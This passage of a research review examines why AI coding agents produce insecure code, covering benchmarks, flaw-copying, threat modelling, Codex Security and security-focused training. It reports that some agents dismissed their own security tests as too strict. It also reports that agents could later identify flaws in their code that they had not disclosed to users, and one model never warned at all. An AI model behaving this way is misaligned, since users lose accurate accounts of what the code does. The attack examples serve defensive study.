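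Extra work on security may still help. Kimi-K3 used its additional steps on the importer to make ordinary use more reliable, whereas in Kabanov's tests, described in the previous section, a review devoted to security raised the joint rate.

Between them, the six agents secured 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. No agent secured the other 252 tasks (56%), and only 19 tasks were secured by all six. Agents were also inconsistent across tasks that involved the same vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 was the most consistent, but it secured all three sizes of task for only 18 of the 150 vulnerabilities.

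The security experts then read 20 failed attempts by each model to find out what had gone wrong:

- Kimi-K3 treated the specification as a complete list of requirements. When its own tests turned up something suspicious, it sometimes decided that the test was too strict.
- GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Anthropic's safety filter also stopped some of Fable 5's attempts.
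- GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was ambiguous, and it sometimes wrote checks that no other code ever called.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro had gaps in basic defences and used incorrect versions of programming interfaces.
- Qwen3.8-Max failed mainly on execution, with programs that froze or became extremely slow on certain inputs.

The audit suggests that no single explanation covers all six models. But it rests on the experts' judgement of 120 attempts, and Wu and colleagues don't report what share of failures each pattern accounts for.

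### Could a developer have known what to protect?

Some of the hidden tests arguably enforce a rule that nobody could have inferred from the request. The best example is LocalAI, an application for running AI models on one's own hardware. Users can install a model by giving its address, and the specification required support for addresses that begin with `file://`, which point to files on the server's own disk. All six agents wrote code that reads whatever file the address names. The hidden tests requested `/etc/passwd`, which lists the computer's user accounts, and the server returned it. The official fix allows only files inside the folder where LocalAI keeps its models. A careful developer might well suspect that users shouldn't be able to read every file on the server, but nothing in the specification indicates which ones they need.

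Wu and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The agent that drafted the specifications never saw the fixes, so it couldn't reveal them or write around them. A second agent, which ran on the same model but could see the fixes, checked every clause and rewrote any that required the vulnerable design. The five experts then did the same. When a second expert independently reviewed 30 tasks, the two experts agreed on more than 93% of them. The official fix passes both sets of tests, so the required features don't rule out a secure answer. Because the tests attack the running program, an agent can also pass with a different defence from the official one.

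These checks show that a secure solution exists and that the specification permits it. But the experts who judged the specifications could see the fix, so the checks don't show that someone who hadn't seen it would think of it. Results from human programmers given the same specifications would help settle this, but Wu and colleagues report none.

Even so, the objection can't explain most of the failures. The joint rate across all six agents was 21.3%. Leaving out server-side request forgery and information exposure, the two types where the missing rule matters most, would raise it only to 23.5%. The agents also failed most memory-safety tasks, where the right behaviour is rarely in dispute.

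### Missing attention or missing knowledge

An agent might write vulnerable code because it hasn't learned the defence, or because it has learned the defence but doesn't use it unprompted. Wu and colleagues tested this by rerunning four of the models with one sentence added to every request. They asked for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" as well as functional, but didn't name any danger.

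| Model | Joint rate without reminder | Joint rate with reminder | Change in functional rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 |

The reminder contained no information about the flaws or how to prevent them, but GPT-5.6-Sol gained 21.5 points, or about 97 tasks, and GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max gained 16.9 and 15.6. A large share of these three models' original failures therefore occurred because they didn't apply what they already knew or could work out. GPT-5.6-Sol could secure nearly half the tasks from the specification and a general request for security, which also weakens the objection about hidden rules.

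The code for most tasks was still insecure after the reminder. The three models that improved reached joint rates of about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety, but stayed close to zero on server-side request forgery and information exposure. Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the models lack secure-coding knowledge. That is possible, but the experiment can't distinguish a lack of knowledge from a failure to recognize where it applies. For example, a model may be able to keep passwords out of a report but fail to recognize that a value it is handling is a password.

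Naming the danger should help to separate the two, since the agent no longer has to notice it unaided. On SusVibes, as the previous section described, doing so raised the joint rate by only about three points. It could also lower functionality by up to seven points, Zhao reports in slides for ICML, a machine-learning conference. However, those tests used much older models. Wu and colleagues did not try naming the flaw in their experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gap a specific warning would close for the models they tested.

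Agents can also notice a danger and still fail to deal with it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases where an agent's code passed the visible checks but was insecure, and sorted them into three groups. In some, the agent never chose a safe method. In others, it recognised the security requirement but built an incomplete defence. In the remaining 52, it added a vulnerability that the original code did not have, such as a password written into the program. A reminder would probably help most with the first group, and could do little for an agent that already treats the problem as solved.

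Wang and colleagues compared two agents and found that the less secure one was less than half as likely to plan and test for hidden risks. This also suggests that inattention to security is a cause, but the two agents ran different models, which could have differed in knowledge as well.

### Copying flaws from surrounding code

Most software projects already contain code when an agent starts work, and agents read that code to see how things are done. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also copy its flaws. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of the existing code, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that code.

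In each of the 96 tasks in their first experiment, an agent had to write the server side of a new web application in a folder next to up to five finished ones. These neighbours were unrelated to the new application, and the request didn't mention them. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the joint rate by 3.4 points on average across three models, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours containing only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application had no consistent effect. Agents therefore seem to copy particular insecure methods rather than simply become careless in a poorly written project.

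The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code that had once contained a memory flaw and asked the agent to rewrite it. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safer in one version of the task than in the other. All five models did worse with the insecure version, by at least 25 points each and 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The five models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the models in Wu and colleagues' tests.

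One pair of tasks comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to write code that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. A neighbouring file did the same job for another type of card, and in the secure version of the project it first checked that the path had room. GPT-5.6 Sol found the file in both versions and copied its method, including the check when there was one. Without the check, a path that was already full made the program crash.

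Sun and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in places with similar code nearby, so the 35.4-point gap is not an estimate for coding in general. They also counted a C or C++ solution as functional if the project compiled, without testing what the code did. Neither choice undermines the comparison within each pair, because the task and the tests were the same. Copying is therefore the best-tested explanation, at least for projects that already contain a relevant flaw.

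The same experiment provides more evidence that agents fail to use what they know. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions by three of the models and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. An agent's account of its reasons may be wrong, but here it agrees with the experiment's results. The agents had rarely mentioned the flaw before they were asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

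The 69.9% probably overstates how useful such a question would be in practice. Sun and colleagues asked the question only about vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise about safe code.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Asking them to follow the project's style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or simply asking for secure code, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. When asked for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol produced it in every attempt in the safer projects and in 68% of attempts in the others. On the web applications, agents warned about bugs also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than agents asked to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good examples from bad ones.

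*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found no such effect. It tested models on 200 functions with known vulnerabilities, showing them either the vulnerable version or the repaired one. Models that saw repaired code reproduced flaws just as often. The results most likely differ because the models in *SoK* received a single function, while Sun and colleagues' agents searched a whole project for examples to follow. The models in *SoK* were also at least a year older.

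Copying may help explain why GPT-5.6-Sol unexpectedly had a higher joint rate in Wu and colleagues' benchmark when it rebuilt much of a project (30.7%) than when it filled in missing functions (20.0%). Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a gap can lead an agent to recreate the original design, including its flaw, whereas an agent that starts afresh chooses its own design. They describe the joint rate as flat or rising with task size for every model, but in their own figures it falls from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mainly because less of that model's code worked. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they didn't vary the surrounding code while keeping the task the same, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

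### What models learn in training

A common explanation for insecure AI-written code is that models learned from insecure human-written code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, traces the problem to the public code used in training, where insecure patterns are common. In TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, an executive at Veracode makes the same argument and adds that the public code includes programs such as WebGoat, which its makers filled with vulnerabilities for teaching. Neither source tests whether insecure training code causes the problem.

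Some indirect evidence supports this. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a path traversal flaw found in many GitHub projects and tested whether several old chatbots, including GPT-3.5, would reproduce it when asked for code to do the same job. The flaw was present in 76 of 80 answers, and in 56 of 80 when the request asked for secure code. Wu and colleagues' experts saw a similar problem in newer models when GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 reproduced a project's vulnerable code from memory, so models can evidently remember published flaws as well as published fixes.

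In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran a small test of whether a model writes more secure code when insecure code is removed from its training data. They used a scanner that flagged about 6% of 113,811 Python functions as vulnerable. They trained one small model on all the functions and another on only those that passed, then gave each model five requests. Most of the answers didn't work at all. The clearest difference was in a database query, where the model trained on filtered code kept the user's text separate from the command and the other model did not. Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak, and the experiment is much too small to support conclusions about today's leading models.

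Insecure training data also can't be the whole explanation. A reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate without changing what the model had learned in training. The TechRadar article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models scored 70% or more on Veracode's tests, compared with 52% for a GPT-5 model that doesn't reason before answering. The article suggests that secure examples in OpenAI's later training may have helped, but Wang and colleagues found that further training on secure solutions alone did not reliably make a model's code more secure. The data may determine which insecure patterns a model knows without determining how often it uses them.

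The last explanation concerns the later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. If the reward depends only on functional tests, a secure program and a vulnerable one get the same reward as long as both work. Training then does nothing to encourage defences, and may discourage them if a strict check rejects an input that a test expects the program to accept. Wu and colleagues suggest that training agents to pass tests could be why they don't anticipate attacks, but did not train any models to check this.

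Researchers could test this explanation by training the same model twice, once with a reward for security and once without, and comparing the code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) provides one part of such a test, a reward model that scores code for vulnerabilities during training. But even if a security reward clearly helped, that would not show that Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6-Sol failed because they were trained without one. That depends on the rewards Anthropic and OpenAI used, so the explanation remains plausible but untested for the leading models.

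## What would it take for an agent to anticipate threats?

Agents often know a defence but fail to recognise that the software needs it. Security engineers work out which defences a system needs through threat modelling. A threat model describes what the system must protect, who might attack it, where they could get in and what should stop them. A team can write one from a design, before any code exists.

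### How threat modelling works

Methods differ in detail, but most of them follow roughly these steps:

1. Describe the system and how data moves through it, usually in a data flow diagram. The diagram shows the people and systems outside the software, the processes that handle data, the places that store it and the flows between them.
2. Mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted part of the system. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), for example, divides a healthcare system into eight zones with different privileges.
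3. List what could go wrong at each element and boundary.
4. Choose a defence for each threat that matters.
5. Check that the defences exist and work.

For the third step, many teams use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories that Microsoft introduced. The table below adapts its definitions from *Systemic Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Multi-cloud Environments* (2023). The examples come from an imaginary website where members set a profile picture by pasting its web address. The server downloads the picture from that address and stores a copy.

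| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example on the picture website |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An attacker changes the picture on another member's account |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | A download overwrites another member's picture |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A member makes the server send requests to another site, and no log links them to the account |
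| Information disclosure | Revealing confidential data | The server downloads a private internal page and shows it to the member |
| Denial of service | Stopping the system from working | The address leads to an enormous file that fills the disk |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than allowed | The server downloads a cloud password, which the attacker uses to control other machines |

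The fourth and sixth threats are easy to miss in the request, which is only about pictures. They are easier to see in a diagram, which shows that the server is inside a trust boundary and can reach internal systems that members can't. A member who chooses the address can reach those systems through the server. This is server-side request forgery, the flaw that agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark almost never avoided.

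The defences follow from the diagram. The server can accept only ordinary web addresses, refuse any that lead to internal machines, and repeat the check whenever a site redirects it. It can also limit the size of the download. A tester can check the address rules by submitting an internal address, an outside address that redirects to an internal one, and a `file://` address, and confirming that all three requests fail.

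A tool can predict server-side request forgery from a design alone. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) gave two tools the diagrams and description of AzureGoat, a deliberately vulnerable cloud application built for security training. Their own tool, which uses GPT-5, predicted the flaw, but Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a fixed library, missed it.

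People also miss threats, and their choice of method affects which ones they find. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar et al., 2026) applied three threat-modeling methods to a small company's partly AI-based system for turning customers' emails into market reports. The methods identified different threats, and they gave limited help with attacks through outside software components and with problems in how people use the system. An agent that followed one of these methods exactly would probably have the same gaps.

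### How well models find threats

Models are good at naming broad kinds of threat but much less reliable about the details. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with experts' threat models for 100 systems on Amazon's cloud. GPT-4.1 named 95% to 99% of the STRIDE categories that the experts had listed, but only 43% to 50% of the specific attack techniques. But the category score doesn't penalise wrong answers, so a model that always listed all six categories would score 100%.

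Small models can struggle even to categorize threats. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight small open models on assigning STRIDE categories to six threats against 5G phone networks. They tried 52 configurations, varying the model, the prompt and the method of selecting output words. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to rely on. Further training on security or telecoms text didn't reliably help. Some answers contained invented categories, or explanations that contradicted the chosen category.

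Those results are weak evidence about today's coding agents, because the models were far smaller and a limit of 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) left them almost no room to reason. The models also only had to classify threats the researchers had already found. An earlier test, *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), used larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Pourhanifeh and colleagues, those models sometimes misread whose viewpoint a threat described and had trouble spotting secondary threats.

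Adamov and colleagues' experiment is a better test of anticipation, because the tools had to produce the threats themselves. The researchers tested the tools on AzureGoat and on VulnBank, a deliberately vulnerable banking application. An expert counted how many of the 70 known vulnerabilities in the two applications matched a predicted threat. The best GPT-5 results covered 65, compared with 39 for Microsoft's tool.

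The comparison favours the GPT-5 tool in some ways. Its result for VulnBank combined two configurations, each run three times, while Microsoft's tool ran once. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk. The researchers also didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have improved its score by listing more threats.

Comparisons with human experts have been less favourable, but they tested older models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with threats that novices and experts had found in two systems involving biometric authentication. The tools did poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and a Claude Sonnet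 model on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some not among the 745, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

Mollaeefar and colleagues attributed the differences between tools about equally to the prompting method and the model's reasoning ability, so a better model should help. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) also found weaknesses in reasoning. The five models it tested, all small or older ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recalled security facts well but did much worse at judging designs and creating secure systems. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unknown how far the newest models still fall short of experts.

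A useful threat model also has to separate serious threats from minor ones. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models rated risks lower than non-senior security staff did. The staff may have overestimated the risks, but an agent that does underrate a threat might find it and still leave out the defence.

### Codex Security

OpenAI offers an agent that builds threat models as part of its search for vulnerabilities. It began in 2025 as a private test called Aardvark, which ran on GPT-5, and became Codex Security in March 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* and OpenAI's *Codex Security*, a help page for the current version, describe four stages:

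1. The agent reads a project's code and writes a threat model covering the places where attackers could get in, the trust boundaries, the sensitive data and the most important paths through the code. The project's owner can read and edit it.
2. It searches for vulnerabilities and uses the threat model to judge which would do the most harm. The first scan covers the project's history, and later scans examine each new commit (a saved set of changes).
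3. It tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated environment, to rule out false alarms.
4. It proposes a patch for a person to review. It doesn't change the project's code by itself.

If a user changes the severity of a finding, the agent can use the correction to refine the threat model for later scans.

In OpenAI's tests, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. When it launched Codex Security, OpenAI reported that the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and made 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one serious finding for every 106 commits. During the trial, the false positive rate fell by more than half, and cases of exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. Fourteen vulnerabilities that the agent found in widely used open-source software received CVE identifiers.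 In OpenAI's own code, it found a server-side request forgery vulnerability and a critical flaw in how the system separated customers' accounts.

These results show that the agent finds real vulnerabilities in mature software. The CVEs are the strongest evidence, while the percentages are harder to interpret. OpenAI didn't report the original false positive rate, so false positives could be rare or common even after halving. The 92% doesn't account for false alarms, and the model may have seen some of the known vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI also didn't compare the agent with a version without a threat model, so the results don't show how much the threat model contributes.

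Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* reports that many security executives expect companies to keep using several suppliers rather than let one AI provider both build and secure their systems.

Codex Security models threats to existing code. The code gives it more information than a short request would, but what a program does may differ from what its owner wanted. If an earlier agent let every member read every file, Codex Security may not be able to tell from the code alone whether the owner intended that. The owner can correct the threat model, but only if they read it and notice the mistake.

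### Anticipating threats before writing code

An agent that models threats before coding can still change the design and prevent a flaw from reaching users. But it has less information at that stage, because some flaws arise from choices made while coding. Experiments on naming risks in advance have had mixed results.

The largest gains come from Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. In their method, BRACE, one model reads the request and names a few weaknesses from the CWE catalogue that could arise. The software then adds the catalogue's descriptions and recommended defences to the request and passes it to the model that writes the code. On short tasks, the method had these effects on six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5:

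| What the coding model received | Average share of code judged safe |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 21.8% |
| The request and a general security reminder | 84.3% |
| The request and the predicted weaknesses | 95.4% |

The reminder produced most of the gain, and the specific warnings added another 11 points. In further tests, four smaller open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time when given the predicted weaknesses and 44.2% when given weaknesses drawn at random. They still reached 88.0% when given only the names and numbers of the predicted weaknesses, without advice on preventing them. Results were best with about three to five entries. Long lists were counterproductive, and with 100 entries the share of safe C++ code fell below 40%. A coding agent therefore can't anticipate threats simply by reading the whole catalogue before each task.

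But these tasks made the danger unusually easy to foresee. Some requests asked for an unsafe method, such as copying a long piece of text into a space too small to hold it. Xu and colleagues also used a small AI classifier to decide whether code was safe, and it agreed with human labels on only 84% of a sample of generated programs. On BaxBench, which attacks complete applications, a general reminder raised the joint rate of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 33.8% to 37.3%. BRACE raised it to 42.2% but lowered the functional rate from 65.9% to 62.0%.

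The method was even less effective in large projects. Zhao and colleagues had agents choose the most relevant weakness types before starting each SusVibes task. Only slightly more solutions both worked and were secure, and fewer solutions worked overall. The agents had difficulty identifying the right risk, and even telling them what it was made little difference. But in Kabanov's later tests, writing a threat model first clearly raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure. This could be because Kabanov's models were newer or because a full threat model is more useful than a list of weakness types, but no experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

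Another approach is to give the agent security requirements that someone has written in advance. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* tested this with a tool that selects requirements from a security manual according to the task and the application's risk level. The tool doesn't know which attacks the benchmark will use. On 28 BaxBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 produced the following results:

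| BaxBench results | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Works and resists the attacks | 17 | 18 |
| Works but fell to an attack | 9 | 3 |
| Does not work | 2 | 7 |

The requirements reduced the number of applications that worked but could be attacked. The number that were both working and secure hardly changed, because more applications failed the functional tests. In four of the six tasks that newly failed, the code was stricter than the tests allowed. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. The experiment was small, with one attempt per task, and the author also wrote the security manual. But it shows why an agent needs to know which restrictions the owner will accept, as well as anticipate threats.

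### What a better model could supply and what only the owner knows

An agent needs general knowledge about attacks, which a better model could supply, and information about the particular application, which may not appear anywhere in the application's code. The table gives examples of both for the picture website.

| What the agent needs | What a better model could supply | What only the owner may know |
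|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of attacks | A redirect can lead the server to an internal machine | Nothing |
| Where the software runs | Whatever the configuration files reveal | Which other systems share the server's network |
| Users and data | Pictures and email addresses are personal data | Whether the members are strangers, colleagues or children |
| Rules about access | The request doesn't say who may see a picture | Who should be able to see it |

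A better model could make more use of existing information. In Adamov and colleagues' tests on VulnBank, the GPT-5 tool covered 46 of 63 vulnerabilities when it had only the diagram and 54 when it also had some project documentation. With further documentation, it covered 52, so more text didn't always help. Vibe-coded projects may have little documentation beyond what the agent wrote itself.

The threat-modelling tools rely on people to fill the remaining gaps. OpenAI advises owners to edit the Codex Security threat model so that it reflects how they run the application. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* makes the organisation responsible for setting an application's risk level, based on how exposed the application is, how sensitive its data is and how much harm an attack could do. A security engineer must approve the decision for the top two of the three levels. The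 benchmark tasks had no owner to set the level, so the experiment used the middle level for all of them.

Safe defaults can make some of this information unnecessary. The picture server can refuse all internal addresses, whatever its network contains, because no ordinary member needs them. A better model could apply many such defaults without being asked. These defaults don't work when some users have a legitimate need for the risky feature. LocalAI, from the previous section, could not refuse every local address, because its users needed files at some of them.

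### Asking the user

When the request doesn't specify a rule, the agent can ask about it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much asking helps with ordinary requirements, though not specifically with security. Its 100 tasks were based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, with some of the requirements removed from the opening request. A second AI model, given the full requirements, played the client. The coding agent could ask it unlimited questions before starting to write code.

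| Share of projects that passed every test | No questions | After questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Agents that asked questions recovered at least half of the performance lost to missing information. The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the projects after asking, so better models seem to be better at finding out what a client wants, building it, or both. Agents didn't always understand the client's answers. Depending on the model, they later gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

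Security questions are harder in two ways. Li and colleagues told the agents to ask about missing details, whereas a vibe coder's agent must realise on its own that there is a security decision to make. The simulated client also always had the answer. A real user could probably say who should see a profile picture, but may not know which internal addresses the server can reach. The agent would have to ask about facts the user knows and work out the technical consequences itself.

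*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon tool that takes this approach. Its agents read a project's code and draft a threat model, and the tool can pause three times for human input. First, a person checks the tool's description of the system. Then an interviewing agent asks how far the project is from release, along with follow-up questions of its own. Finally, the person reviews each threat, removes false alarms and adds anything missing. Leo and colleagues don't assume the user is a security expert, but they say an expert must review the results before anyone relies on them in a live system.

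Beginners may not be able to do that review. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 41 participants had to decide which proposed threats were real. Those with access to an AI model accepted more false threats, and all of them took the first advice it gave. Most knew little about security, which may explain part of the difference. Jha and colleagues raise a similar concern that users can get into the habit of automatically approving coding agents' requests for permission. An agent that asked too many security questions could get equally careless answers.

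### Keeping the threat model current

A threat model can become wrong when the software or its surroundings change. If the picture website adds private albums, the server will hold data the original threat model didn't cover. Moving the server onto a company's internal network would make server-side request forgery more dangerous, even if the code stayed the same.

Codex Security addresses part of this problem by checking each new commit against the project and its threat model. This can reveal a new flaw in the code, but a commit won't show that the owner has moved the server or opened the site to the public. OpenAI advises teams to keep refining the threat model as they learn more. Its published results count vulnerabilities but don't show how often the threat models are wrong or out of date.

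Asking all the questions at the start wouldn't be enough either. Li and colleagues found that, of the requirements missing from clients' first requests in the original freelance jobs, an average of 31% emerged after the first quarter of the conversation. The coding agent can change too. Jha and colleagues recommend repeating security tests whenever the underlying model changes, because an update can make a previously safe way of working unsafe.

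### Scoring a threat model

Developers can't tell whether a new model is better at anticipating threats without a way to score the threat models it writes. Such a score would also help train models to plan for security. The studies above use three main scoring methods, each with a different weakness.

The most direct way to evaluate the threats an AI model predicts is to compare them with an expert's threat model, but experts disagree and overlook things, so the AI model may lose credit for finding a real threat that the expert missed. Known vulnerabilities are a firmer standard because the flaws are certainly there. However, Adamov and colleagues ignored predicted threats that matched no known flaw, because a system can have any number of valid threats. Ignoring unmatched threats makes it hard to penalise a tool for producing a list too long to use. ThreatForest produced an average of 12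 threats and 240 attack steps per application, which is a lot for a vibe coder to read.

The third method is to grade each threat for quality. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters and fits the particular system. Leo and colleagues had a panel of AI models grade the output against a 16-part rubric and had experts review the scores. ThreatForest scored between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1 for its threats, attack plans and defences. A single prompt to the same model did as well or better on the quality of individual items, but covered fewer threats. A well-written list can score highly on a rubric even if it leaves out the most dangerous threat.

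Researchers can also test the code written from a threat model instead of the threat model itself, as Kabanov did. A long or well-written list of threats then gets credit only if the code becomes safer. This test also measures two abilities together, because an agent can foresee an attack and still fail to prevent it, as some of Kabanov's models did.

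## Can training teach agents to think about security unasked?

Kabanov's agents wrote safer code after drafting a threat model, but they drafted one only because they were instructed to. A vibe coder is unlikely to ask for that. Training might instead teach models to plan for attacks whatever the task. The most direct test of this idea is SecureVibe, a training method that Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research published in September 2026.

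### What the more secure agent did differently

Wang and colleagues first looked for habits that distinguish secure agents from insecure ones. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes with the same harness, and compared the two agents on the tasks where both wrote working code. They recorded three behaviours, counting each only if it addressed the flaw that the task was built around: planning (identifying a risk and a response to it), coding (adding a protection) and testing (writing or running a security check). Qwen, the less secure agent, planned and tested for that flaw less than half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

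They then calculated the correlation between each behaviour and security, on a scale from −1 to 1. The first column of figures shows whether GPT-5.6 Sol's security lead over Qwen was larger on tasks where it also led in the behaviour. The second compares GPT-5.6 Sol's secure and insecure solutions, 166 in all.

| Behaviour aimed at the right flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol against Qwen | Within GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
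| Planning | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coding | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Testing | 0.19 | 0.20 |

These correlations don't prove that planning or testing made the code secure. The two models differ in many other ways. Even within one model, an easier task could make the agent more likely both to foresee the danger and to prevent it. The coding figure is also partly circular, because an agent that adds the right protection has already done most of what the security test checks.

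One result in the study is a reason not to read its correlations as causal. When Wang and colleagues counted all security tests, including those aimed at the wrong danger, testing had a correlation of −0.19 with security. Running security tests is unlikely to make code less secure, but agents may run more of them on tasks that are already difficult. The figures do suggest that general caution helps little unless the agent finds the relevant threat.

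### Four kinds of practice

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Another open model, MiniMax M2.7, attempted 240 tasks 20 times each, and Wang and colleagues kept only successful attempts. Of these tasks, 100 came from PatchEval-Gen, where an agent adds a missing feature to a real project, and 140 from AutoBaxBench, where it builds the server side of a web application. The examples covered four kinds of work:

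| Training task | What the model receives | What counts as success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | A description of the feature | The code passes the functional and security tests | 505 |
| Security-focused coding | The description and the flaw to avoid | The code passes both sets of tests | 938 |
| Security planning | The description and a list of possible flaw types | The model picks the right type | 95 |
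| Security testing | The description and the right flaw type | The model's test can tell a vulnerable version from a secure one | 110 |

The planning task comes closest to the threat modelling that agents need to do unasked, although choosing from a list is easier than working out what could go wrong. The first task is meant to represent ordinary vibe coding, but its requests included a general reminder to follow good security practice, according to the paper's appendix.

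### How the reward works

Wang and colleagues then tried two ways of training the model further. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely in future. Each attempt earns a reward:

- −1 if the agent submits no valid patch (a set of changes to the code)
- −0.75 if the patch can't be applied to the project
- −0.5 if the code doesn't work, even if it passes the security tests
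- 0.5 if the code works but fails the security tests
- 1 if the code passes both

Training then compares each attempt with the others at the same task. The result, called the advantage, is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the zip importer from the first section. One is secure, two work but let files land outside the upload folder, and in the fourth the agent submits nothing.

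| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 1 | 0.75 | +1.00 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.33 |
| Works but is insecure | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.33 |
| No patch | −1 | −1.25 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squares of the differences in the third column average 0.5625, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.75. Dividing each difference by 0.75 gives the advantages.

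Training now makes the secure importer more likely, but it also makes the insecure ones slightly more likely, because they scored above the group's average. If the fourth attempt had been secure too, the mean would have been 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, giving each secure attempt an advantage of +1 and each insecure one −1. Training with this reward therefore makes working but insecure code less likely only when the group's average is above 0.5, which requires at least one secure attempt.

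If all four attempts work but have the same flaw, they earn the same reward and the method discards the group, so a model that never avoids a particular flaw can't learn to avoid it this way. In the training data that Wang and colleagues analysed, about 30% of attempts at AutoBaxBench tasks earned the full reward, compared with 15% for PatchEval-Gen. For one type of flaw, which lets users upload dangerous files, no attempt succeeded.

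### Learning from a copy with hints

The second method can teach the model something even when all its attempts fail. It uses two copies of the same model and works as follows:

1. The first copy attempts a task from the ordinary request.
2. The second copy reads the same request and attempt, along with hints about the danger. At each point in the attempt, it calculates which words or symbols it would be likely to write next.
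3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

Suppose the first copy is about to write code that saves an uploaded file to disk. The second copy, which has the hints, gives a higher probability to code that checks the file's path first, so training makes the first copy more likely to include that check. After enough examples, the model should behave more like it would with hints, even when it has none. Wang and colleagues combined this feedback with the rewards described above.

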